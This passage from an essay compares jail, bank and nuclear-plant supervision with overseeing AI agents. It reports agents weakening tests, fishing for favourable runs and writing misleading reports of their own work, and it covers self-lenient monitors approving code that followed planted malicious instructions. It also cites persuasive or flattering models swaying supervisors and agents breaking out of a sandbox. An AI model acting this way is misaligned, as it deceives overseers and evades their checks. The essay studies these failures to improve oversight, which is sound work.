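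The human in the model also can't stop an agent that doesn't ask, whereas in practice a user can interrupt it or an automatic check can block it. The players also need somewhere safe to practise, which Overman and Bayati consider feasible when the human is an expert but harder when a beginner supervises a very capable agent. A beginner may know only that the agent shouldn't delete a file, and so halt the task to prevent the harm, which gives the agent a reason not to ask next time.

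### Quiet corrections and written reports

An officer can settle an argument with a few words, more quickly than by filing a report, but the next shift may never hear about it. If the same two men argue in front of three different officers in a week, each may think it is the first time. A call to a response team, by contrast, usually leaves a record.

Direct supervision doesn't always reduce paperwork, though. Inmates complained that officers enforced petty rules that other institutions would have ignored. An inmate under direct supervision might get a written report for an untidy room, while indirect institutions reserved reports for much more serious behavior. Officers who are close enough to notice small things still have to choose which ones to write down, and their reports can include many untidy rooms but leave out a threat that an officer talked someone out of carrying out.

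Developers who use agents make the same choice. In the invoicing example, the developer can tell the agent to restore the test and carry on, which takes about two minutes. Suppose 40 developers each do this once a month. Together they spend 80 minutes, and the company has no incidents on record, so whoever could change the agents' instructions for everyone doesn't know there is a reason to. If reporting each case took 15 minutes, the developers would spend ten hours a month on it, so it is understandable that they don't.

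Software can record interruptions without a form. Anthropic used a model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A company could do the same with its own agents by saving the actions just before each interruption and asking the user for a one-line reason, though somebody would still have to read the results.

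A full report is worth the time when a quick correction can't repair the harm. If an agent has emailed customer records to the wrong address, the developer can stop it from sending more, but others have to warn the customers and may need to revoke access for every agent with the same instructions. The developer should stop the agent before writing the report, because an agent that acts every 10 seconds could take another 90 actions in the 15 minutes a report might take.

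## When closeness distorts the supervisor's judgement

An officer who settles a quarrel without writing a report usually has a good reason, but the habit can also be an early sign of capture, in which a supervisor loses independent judgement by becoming close to, or influenced by, those they supervise. Capture is the main argument against putting the supervisor inside the unit, because the contact that teaches an officer what is normal in a pod also gives the officer reasons to overlook things there.

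### From extra coffee to an escape

One officer can't run a room of 50 inmates by force. The officer needs them to go to their cells on time and keep their arguments short, so small favors make sense. Suppose an inmate who often calms the others down asks for decent coffee, which the rules forbid, and the officer brings it. A week later, the officer finds a stash of pills in the man's cell. If the officer reports it, the man will stop helping and might mention the coffee. If the officer throws the pills away and says nothing, the next report will be harder to write, because it could expose two breaches instead of one. Nobody has bribed or threatened the officer, and each step is only a little worse than the one before.

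Kevin Gilmartin and Russell Davis, of the Pima County sheriff's department, described a similar progression in a paper in the National Institute of Corrections' *Proceedings of the First Annual Symposium on New Generation Jails* (1986). They called it a "Stockholm syndrome", after a bank robbery in Stockholm in which hostages came to side with the robber. First, an officer starts saying "we" to mean the inmates and himself. He then searches less thoroughly because he believes "my people would not do that". Later he brings in food or coffee and thinks of it as good management. Finally, he pities a particular inmate and may take serious risks for him.

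Gilmartin and Davis drew on twelve cases from one institution over three years. The officers' offenses ranged from sex with an inmate on duty to a successful plot to help someone escape. All twelve had satisfactory or outstanding records before that, and their pre-employment psychological tests showed no common pattern. But all twelve saw the job as central to who they were, had few close relationships outside it, and had just gone through a personal crisis. In several cases, managers had responded to the crisis with a reprimand. Each officer had coped well enough until a new post brought daily contact with a small group of inmates.

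The cases are real, but the explanation is clinical opinion. Gilmartin and Davis chose these 12 officers because they had sided with the inmates, and didn't compare them with other officers. Suppose 40 others at the same institution were also lonely, devoted to the job and going through a divorce, but did nothing wrong. The profile would then fit 52 officers, only 12 of whom had sided with the inmates. The paper doesn't give enough information to rule this out.

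The proceedings also note that these cases came from an indirect-supervision jail. The editors included the paper because they thought the problem might matter even more under direct supervision. That is plausible, but the cases can't confirm it. They show only that indirect supervision doesn't prevent capture if some posts still involve close daily contact.

Researchers would need to count staff misconduct per officer in comparable jails with and without direct supervision to find out whether direct supervision makes capture more common. Gilmartin and Davis provide no such count, and one would be hard to interpret. The officer in a pod is often the person best placed to discover contraband there and works out of sight of most colleagues, so an officer who is hiding contraband may go undetected for a long time. A lower count in a direct-supervision jail might therefore reflect more honest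 officers or managers who are less aware of misconduct.

### Stress, burnout and sick leave

If Gilmartin and Davis are right that officers are most vulnerable during a crisis, it matters whether working in a pod is more stressful than other jail work. Wener's review found mixed results. *A Secondary Data Analysis of Staff Reaction to the Transition* (Woodruff, 2010) analyzed surveys that Kane County, Illinois, gave its staff shortly before moving from a corridor jail to a direct-supervision jail in 2008, and again about a year later.

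| Staff who agreed that | Before the move | One year after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision increases officers' stress | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| They felt burned out | 81.1% | 59.2% |
| They had thought the design safer when they first heard of it | 21.6% | 34.6% |

None of these changes was statistically significant in Woodruff's tests, which compared all five possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The fall in burnout came closest, and would narrowly pass the usual threshold in a simpler test that only separated those who agreed from those who didn't. But choosing a test after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely.

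The surveys have bigger problems than the choice of test. Only 38 of 117 staff returned the first one and 54 of 140 the second, which also went to civilian employees. Staff who found the new jail unbearable may have left before the second survey or ignored it. The safety question in the table also asked what people had thought when they first heard of the design, so the later answers may reflect a change of memory. When the surveys asked whether staff currently thought the design safer, the share who agreed rose from 34 percent to about half. (Woodruff gives 43.5 percent for the second survey, but that seems to be the figure for both surveys combined.)

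So the officers' fears about stress and danger don't seem to have grown once they had worked in the pods, although most of those who replied still thought the design increased stress. Recorded infractions fell by about half, from an average of 47 to 24, while the average population fell only from 677 to 646. Inmates may well have behaved better, but capture would also lower this count by making officers reluctant to report infractions. There is no sign that this happened in Kane County, but we can't rule it out from the count.

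Sick leave is a useful check on surveys because it comes from attendance records. In the National Institute of Corrections proceedings, Nelson reports that sick leave had fallen at all but one of the direct-supervision jails that answered a questionnaire. The exception was Pima County, where staff had worked overtime for 18 months with one day off a week. At the rebuilt Tombs in Manhattan, staff took 1,810 fewer sick days in 1984 than they would have at the average rate of the city's other four jails, or about five and a half fewer days for each of its 330 staff.

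The Tombs comparison is fairly good because all five jails had the same employer. However, the Tombs also had a new building and may have attracted healthier or keener staff. Nelson, who was promoting direct supervision, accepted that nobody could say for certain why staff at the Tombs took less sick leave.

### Breaks, rotation and outside review

Gilmartin and Davis still considered direct supervision by far the best way to run a jail, and their remedies keep officers in the pods. They wanted officers to eat with colleagues away from the unit, talk through the shift before going home, and have managers who listened to them. They also wanted struggling officers to have somewhere else to work. Contra Costa County could move such officers to policing outside the jail, and the federal system could send them to a traditional prison. In Pima County and some other new jails, 70 to 90 percent of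 officers worked in pods, so there were few other posts. These remedies are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them.

Rotation limits how close an officer can get to any group of inmates, but it also means the officer knows them less well. Pima's officers estimated that they spent about 7 percent of each three-month posting getting used to the inmates. With a weekly rotation, they would spend nearly all of their time adjusting. The best interval depends on how quickly capture develops, and Gilmartin and Davis don't say how long it took to develop in their twelve officers.

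Distance can also distort an officer's judgement. Gilmartin and Davis argue that when bars separate officers from inmates, each side treats the other as a symbol, and officers become indifferent or brutal. Their evidence is the Stanford prison experiment, but its guards and prisoners were volunteers playing roles, so we can learn little from it about officers in real jails. At Rikers Island, officers logged tours they had not made, which is more convincing evidence that officers can neglect inmates without being close to them.

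The Rikers managers who overlooked avoidable uses of force by their own staff are another reason why a review should come from outside the jail. Even a reviewer who never meets the inmates can be too close to the officers.

### Talking a supervisor round

An AI agent can't threaten to report its supervisor over a cup of coffee, but it can be agreeable. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. An agent can also argue its case when a supervisor asks it to explain itself.

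AI models are now very good at arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and rate it again. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

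The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. These limits also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. A developer who asks why a test changed and gets ten fluent reasons may also find it hard to tell whether the agent made any of them up.

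Asking for shorter answers might help, but perhaps only if they are much shorter. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and roughly halving the length of the AI's responses did not detectably weaken the effect. Neither did removing the instruction to persuade, as long as the AI could still offer facts and counterarguments. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions without any instruction to persuade. So an agent that wrongly concludes the failing test was out of date, and explains why, may convince the developer too, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

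Slow, everyday influence looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

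The 1-point result is reassuring about the gradual kind of capture that Gilmartin and Davis feared. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the outside world. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But a supervisor starts one whenever they ask an agent to justify what it did, so the 21-point result may be more relevant to oversight through interaction. The covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas an agent's work comes up in nearly every exchange with its supervisor.

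Neither study tested persuasion on people whose task is to supervise. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors as possible targets, but their participants were online volunteers with opinions about policy. A developer should be harder to persuade, because they can check the version history and usually have some reason to be suspicious. But the persuaders in that study were strangers, while a developer may have worked with the same agent for months and come to rely on it. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That matters for an election, but it comes too late to help a developer who approves a change in the next minute.

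A good working relationship with an agent is not evidence that it is reliable. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. Compared with the people it argued out of the theory, those it misled rated it as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which is some support for outside review. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some support for training, too. It tested a general warning given before the conversation, though against political arguments rather than an agent's excuses.

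People can also rely on an agent too much without being persuaded of anything. Anthropic's professional testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous command late in a session, although the agent had not argued with or flattered them. By then they had approved many harmless commands in a row. Training people to resist persuasion probably wouldn't fix this, but fewer approval prompts or shorter sessions might.

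### Lenient monitors

Replacing the human with an AI monitor removes the boredom, but AI monitors can be biased too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten AI models judge their own actions leniently. They sometimes gave a model an action to review in a new conversation, and sometimes placed the same action earlier in the conversation, as if the model had just taken it.

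Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. The bias was stronger for bad work than for good work, so the ratings also became less useful for telling the two apart. A monitor rated working code above faulty code 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, but 89 percent of the time when it rated its code in the same response in which it wrote it. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help.

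In extreme cases the judgement reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a monitor that the same model had written the code had little effect. The bias came from the monitor's place in the conversation, which suggests starting a new conversation for every review. This is like bringing in an officer from another unit, and a company can do it thousands of times a day. It doesn't remove every bias, because Khullar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models preferred text from related models. A company that can afford it should probably use a monitor from a different developer for some reviews.

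The bias was strongest when a model judged work it had just done itself, and often small or absent when researchers had substituted someone else's work. A company that tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem. The models in the study are several generations old, so the company would need to repeat the test on the model it uses.

### An agent's account of its own work

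A supervisor who trusts an agent is likely to read its report and skip the records behind it, but the report can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better method for training AI models. Both agents stopped making progress and started repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better.

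If a method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points without any improvement in the method.

The agents' own records showed they knew this. Claude Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. Both agents also presented methods as new when their written reasoning showed they had borrowed from existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but Epoch's researchers had to check every result. The invoicing agent's claim that all tests pass can mislead in the same way, without being directly untrue.

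Epoch's test covered only one research task, but agents also leave things out of reports on ordinary work. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared each final report with the record of the run. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, the report was misleading because the agent didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with misleading reports as in the runs where they opened every file.

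A developer could ask whether the agent had read everything, but couldn't tell from the answer whether it was true. It would be safer to have a short program list, next to the agent's report, any files the agent was supposed to read but didn't open. The list wouldn't show whether the agent paid any attention to the files it did open.

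## Which jail findings carry over to AI agents

A jail finding carries over to AI agents only if the mechanism behind it also operates in them and someone can measure it there. The two settings differ so much that a method can work well in a jail pod and do nothing for a company that uses AI agents. For example, a short program can list every file an agent opened, while no jail could record everything an inmate did in a day.

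An officer's power to cancel an evening's television works because the inmate wants to watch it, but an agent has no leisure time to lose. Mechanisms that sound plausible for agents should still be tested. Agents may answer more honestly when a supervisor is polite, but a company shouldn't rely on this until somebody compares their answers to polite and rude supervisors.

| Jail finding | Carries over? | Reasoning | How to measure it in agents |
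|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: an officer in the unit deters trouble and notices it | Partly | Some agents act differently when they expect a monitor, but software can notice trouble with nobody present | Tell a random half of the agents about the monitor and audit both halves |
| Familiarity: an officer who knows the inmates notices unusual behavior | Partly | People can learn an agent's habits, but a new model version can change them overnight | Compare the detection rates of experienced and new supervisors |
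| Disclosure: inmates tell a nearby officer about problems | Doubtful | Agents sometimes admit faults, but not for an inmate's reasons, such as wanting protection | Count admissions after known faults and false confessions after clean runs |
| Quick response: an officer in the unit can act at once | Yes | Harm grows with delay in both settings, usually much faster with an agent | Count the agent's actions between the fault and the stop |
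| Capture: closeness weakens an officer's judgement | Yes, in another form | Agents can persuade supervisors or lull them into approving things, without favors or blackmail | Plant dangerous requests early and late in a working relationship |

The value of responding quickly carries over most clearly, but that doesn't mean a person should respond, because software can block a command before a supervisor finishes reading it.

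### What agents lack and what their records add

An officer who understands inmates' reputations, debts and alliances can sometimes see a fight coming. Many agents last only as long as a task, so a supervisor can't get to know them over several months. In *Fast horses*, the blogger itone describes a program called Gas Town that runs agents as short sessions, restarts them continuously, and saves whatever they need to remember in external storage. The model, its instructions and its stored notes do last, so the supervisor has to learn about those instead.

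Agents do influence each other in rudimentary ways. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats that an automated check had accepted, so a bad habit can spread through a team. But a company can trace the copying in its records, while there may be no record of a debt between two inmates.

An officer's rewards and penalties have no obvious equivalent for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf. It points out that employers usually motivate people through self-interest, which AI agents may not have. Giving agents self-interest could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agents also often do harm because they can't do a task properly, and rewards won't fix that.

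*AI & Humans* (2026) argues that individual AIs often respond to incentives much as people do. Developers change a model's later behavior when they score its attempts during training, but a supervisor who uses the finished model can't retrain it while it works. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that anyone who wants to change an agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds as a person would.

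Speed, copying and nearly complete records all favor instrumentation, as does the ability to change a situation and run it again. An officer can't rerun an afternoon in the dayroom without the argument over the telephone, but a company can rerun an agent's task with different instructions. Suppose the company suspects that the invoicing agent weakened the test because its instructions said that all tests must pass. It can run the task 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. If the agent weakens the test in 30 runs with the sentence and 4 without it, the sentence is very probably a cause.

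Interaction still has a role when the goal is unclear. *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said what the agent may sell, to whom, or how it may advertise. Even with a perfect log of the agent's actions, a monitor couldn't tell whether the user would have approved of them. Somebody has to ask the user, and the agent is often in the best position to do it. American agency law, which covers people who act for others, requires a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification.

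Conversation may also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. A developer who asks the invoicing agent whether it found anything unexpected might learn that two customers share an account number, a problem unrelated to rounding. This advantage is limited because a company can also instruct an AI monitor to report anything odd. That instruction would probably lead to more false alarms, though, and the monitor would still lack whatever the developer knows about those two customers.

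### When a new model version arrives

Suppose a developer has worked with the same coding agent for six months and has learned that it tends to weaken a test after three failed attempts at a fix. The company then installs a new version of the model. Some of what the developer knows still applies because it concerns the work. The correct invoice totals and the most important tests are the same. Likewise, in the fruit-fly laboratory, a walking fly's front legs alternate no matter which model labels them.

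Knowledge of the agent's habits is much less reliable. In peralice's tests, a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark had little effect on Claude Fable 5.1 but sharply reduced cheating by Fable 5.2. Anyone relying on experience with the older version would have been wrong about the newer one.

The developer's old suspicions are still useful as a list of things to check, but a developer who watches for weakened tests may miss a new habit, such as deleting files.

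A company that updates its model replaces all of its agents at once with others that have the same names and jobs. Jails rarely face such a sudden change. When officers at Pima rotated to a new post, the incoming officer could ask the previous one about the same inmates.

The company has an advantage, though, because it can run the new version on hundreds of old tasks before installing it. Suppose the old version weakened tests in 2 percent of runs and the new one does so in 6 percent. The company would need about 375 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The comparison covers only habits that somebody has defined, and the new version may recognize an old task as a test. It would be safer to also have a few developers use the new version first and watch it closely for a week or two.

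An automated monitor that has learned what is normal from earlier runs may also need fresh runs for each version. Manheim and Homewood recommend reassessing supervision whenever a system or its use changes. Their example is a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over when rain blinds its sensors. The plan fails if a family starts using the car to transport children, even though the car is the same.

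### Managing agents like employees

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that most methods for supervising people will also work on agents, and some will work better. For example, employers limit employees' access to what they need, but can't be very strict about it because most employees do many different jobs in a week. A company can make a separate copy of an agent for each task, give it only the files it needs, and delete it if the result is bad.

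Human programmers also make mistakes, so many companies already keep old versions of their code, test new code automatically, have an experienced developer review it, and release it gradually. For larger decisions, people write a proposal and others review it before anyone acts. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes a year, a month of review adds little to the total time. The person who ordered the factory may also see from the plans that they left something out of their instructions.

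This is a good argument for using familiar controls, but not for putting an officer in the pod, because restricted access, stored versions and review before release are closer to the locks and records of indirect supervision. Understanding AI also suggests that an agent in a sandbox needs little close monitoring. A reader objected in a comment on the article that sandboxes work only if the agent can't break out, and approval works only if it can't persuade people to approve. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

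*Governing AI Agents* raises a different problem. Relying on people to check agents is awkward because companies use agents partly in the hope that they will do better than people. The paper considers AI monitors promising but warns that they carry the same risks as the agents they watch.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, question whether people can predict where agents will go wrong. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may admit to not knowing calculus, whereas language models make mistakes on seemingly random topics and sound just as confident when they are wrong. Finding one error in a spot check therefore helps a reviewer less when the work was done by an agent. If a person makes ten errors in one batch of invoices, finding one shows the reviewer where to look for the other nine, but it is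 little help if an agent has scattered the ten across a thousand invoices.

The objection applies more to factual slips than to shortcuts. Agents weaken tests when the tests fail, so a supervisor knows where to look for shortcuts. Schneier and Sanders were also writing about models that are now nearly two years old. They suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check that no employee would tolerate.

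Companies can take the comparison between AI agents and employees too far. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues gave human resources and finance managers documents with deliberate errors. They told each manager that the author was an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex, or an AI colleague called Alex-3. Overall, the label made no significant difference. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents as staff, those who thought Alex-3 had written the documents checked them 16 percent less intensively than those who thought a tool had.

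That result is tentative. About 23 percent of the managers surveyed worked at such companies. If each of the 813 usable responses came from a different manager, and the same share holds among them, the result rests on roughly 190 people split among three groups. Still, a company loses little by not giving its agents job titles. Some companies use the label but try to avoid the problem. Fortune (2026) quotes an executive at the bank BNY who says the bank monitors its "digital employees" continuously and its people remain accountable for them.

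*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls human management structures a reasonable starting point for agents but leaves open whether they are the best one. That seems right, as long as a company tests each method it borrows.

### Surprise inspections at Italian banks

Bank supervisors also choose between visiting and reading records, and some of their evidence is better than the evidence from jails. Italian banks send the Bank of Italy monthly reports on their balance sheets and lending, and inspectors also visit without warning. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) examines inspections of mutual banks, which mostly lend to small and medium-sized local businesses. Each year the supervisor lists the eligible banks, and a computer program chooses among them almost at random.

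Within three months of an inspection, banks increased the stock of loans they classified as bad by about 3.6 percent, compared with eligible banks that were not inspected. So many borrowers were unlikely to get into trouble just as the inspectors arrived, so the monthly reports had probably understated losses.

This study is direct evidence of detection, unlike the jail findings on violence. But the supervised bank writes the monthly reports, so they are more like an agent's summary of its own work than a machine log. Inspectors check the quality of the loans behind the reports and can force a bank to reclassify them. The equivalent check for an agent is to open the files behind its report, which software can do without asking the agent anything. So the study is a strong reason to check self-reports, but it can't show how much the inspectors learned by talking to staff.

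Inspected banks also cut lending to failing firms by about 66 percent relative to uninspected banks, lost more board members and hired more staff for their own control units. This part of the finding carries over poorly to AI agents because it depends on the bank retaining what it learned from the inspection. An agent that starts each session afresh will repeat its mistake unless somebody changes its instructions, stored notes or model.

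Less rigorous evidence also suggests that visits have lasting effects on banks. Starling Insights describes a study of commercial property lending by European banks. After on-site inspections, banks set aside more money against bad loans and kept doing so. The effect of narrower, targeted reviews lasted up to a year. Supervisors probably chose which banks to inspect. The researchers adjusted for differences in risk, but they may not have accounted for everything the supervisors knew.

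*The Effect of Off-Site Examination* (Shin, 2022) used the pandemic, when American examiners stopped visiting banks, as a natural experiment. Banks far from the examiners' field office then took more risk than banks close to it. The examiners may have known less about the distant banks to begin with, but the pandemic could also have affected those banks differently for other reasons. Greater risk-taking is evidence about how well supervision deters risk, not how well it detects it.

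Remote records are valuable in their own right. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examines an unexpected cut in off-site surveillance by the US Federal Reserve. The affected banks manipulated their reported earnings more, and their market value fell by about 7 percent relative to book value. They also seem to have paid for more internal audits to make up for the lost supervision. HKUST (2026), a Hong Kong university's article about this research, concludes that remote technology may not be enough without on-site inspections. This may be true, but the research tested only the effects of reducing remote surveillance.

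In the 1980s, some American savings and loan associations had almost no supervision, embedded or remote. The regional office that oversaw them moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department left, Bank Director reports. Two field agents remained for almost 500 institutions. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the loss of supervision led institutions to take more risk and made their failures more expensive, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent ones. The episode shows that supervision matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether examiners should visit institutions or read their reports.

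### Inspectors based at nuclear plants

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant resembles the officer in the pod more than a bank inspector does, because the resident works at the same site for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used resident inspectors since the late 1970s. Before that, inspectors traveled from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979).

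Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, found that resident inspectors spent 53.4 percent of their working time on inspection, compared with about 25 percent for regional inspectors. Residents could walk around unescorted and make surprise visits at night, and they reached incidents sooner. Many of the 62 employees interviewed from the companies that ran the plants said they would volunteer more than a question required if the inspector was personable and concentrated on major safety issues. People expect direct supervision to produce this kind of disclosure.

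The comparison measures time, so it doesn't show that residents found more problems. The NRC was also reporting on its own program before a full evaluation. Plant companies liked the residents but wouldn't say that they made plants safer.

Congress worried about capture from the beginning. In response, the NRC limited postings to between three and five years, assigned at least two inspectors to each operating site, and barred them from sharing car rides with plant staff. Supervisors listened for phrases such as "my licensee" (the company that holds the plant's license), much as Gilmartin and Davis worried about officers who said "my people". Most NRC staff saw no loss of objectivity. A few thought resident inspectors might be reporting fewer violations, but Greher and colleagues point out that a plant that fixes problems promptly will also have fewer violations. Recorded incidents in a jail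 are ambiguous for the same reason.

The pandemic could have been a natural experiment here too. In 2020 the NRC reduced residents' time on site and had inspectors do some of their work through video calls and shared data. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) found that total inspection hours were similar to those in 2018 and that inspectors received more plant data than before. But according to the audit, the NRC had not examined in enough detail how the changes affected inspection results, and the possible effects were unclear. Some of those consulted feared that inspectors would miss chance conversations in which plant staff mention a developing problem.

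Inspectors could not make up several missed inspections because the work had to take place while a plant was shut down for refueling. The NRC later concluded that some on-site work had no suitable remote substitute. This limitation does not carry over well to AI agents, because a company with good logs can inspect an agent's work the following month.

In March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce inspections. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut in routine inspection hours at 38 percent, including earlier changes and proposed ones. The plan keeps two resident inspectors at each plant but moves inspections off site when documents and interviews are enough. An agency's decision is weak evidence of what works, but this one is useful because it distinguishes interviewing people, which inspectors can do remotely, from being on site.

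### An experiment with planted faults

None of these studies compares questioning with records while holding everything else constant. An experiment on AI agents could do this fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign supervisors to four groups and have them look for faults in agents' work. Every group would get the agent's final report and the files it changed. The first group would get nothing else, the second could also question the agent, the third could also see a monitor's alerts and the logs behind them, and the fourth could do both. Every supervisor would have the same time per task, so that no group could do better just by working longer.

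All four groups can review the same runs, since researchers can copy a saved session and let each supervisor question a separate copy. A jail could not repeat the same afternoon for four different officers.

Suppose the researchers want to tell a detection rate of 40 percent from one of 60 percent. At the usual error levels (a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that isn't there and a 20 percent chance of missing a real one), the number of faults each group must review is:

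(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

About 95 faults per group would therefore be enough if every review were independent. But each supervisor's results will be correlated, because some supervisors are better than others. If each supervisor reviews ten faults and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, each group needs 1.9 times as many faults, or about 180. With four clean runs for every faulty one, each group would review 900 runs. At ten minutes a run, the four groups together would need 600 hours, or 72 people working a little over eight hours each.

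Testing whether questioning helps less when supervisors already have monitor data would require about twice as many faults, because it compares two differences, the gain from questioning with that data and the gain without it. A smaller study could still determine whether supervisors find more faults with questioning alone or with monitor data alone.

How researchers create the faults could decide the result. If they insert an error into the finished files, the agent has nothing to admit, which puts questioning at a disadvantage. If they instead give the agent an opportunity to cheat and keep the runs in which it did, the comparison is fairer to questioning, but the agent may suspect that it is being tested. Researchers should use both kinds of fault and report the results separately. They should also include some faults that the monitor's instructions don't cover, because otherwise the experiment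 can't test whether people find problems that nobody thought to measure.

The clean runs give the false alarm rate. To measure delay, researchers would need supervisors to watch some agents while the agents work, and would count the minutes and the agent's actions between a fault and the supervisor's report. An average delay would leave out the faults that nobody found, so a better measure would be the share of all faults that each group found within one minute, five minutes, and by the end of the task.

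A longer version could test whether familiarity with an agent helps supervisors find faults. Supervisors would work with one agent for six weeks, then a random half would switch to a new model version without being told. New supervisors would review the same runs. If the experienced supervisors find more faults than the newcomers only before the switch, most of what they had learned was about the old model rather than the work.
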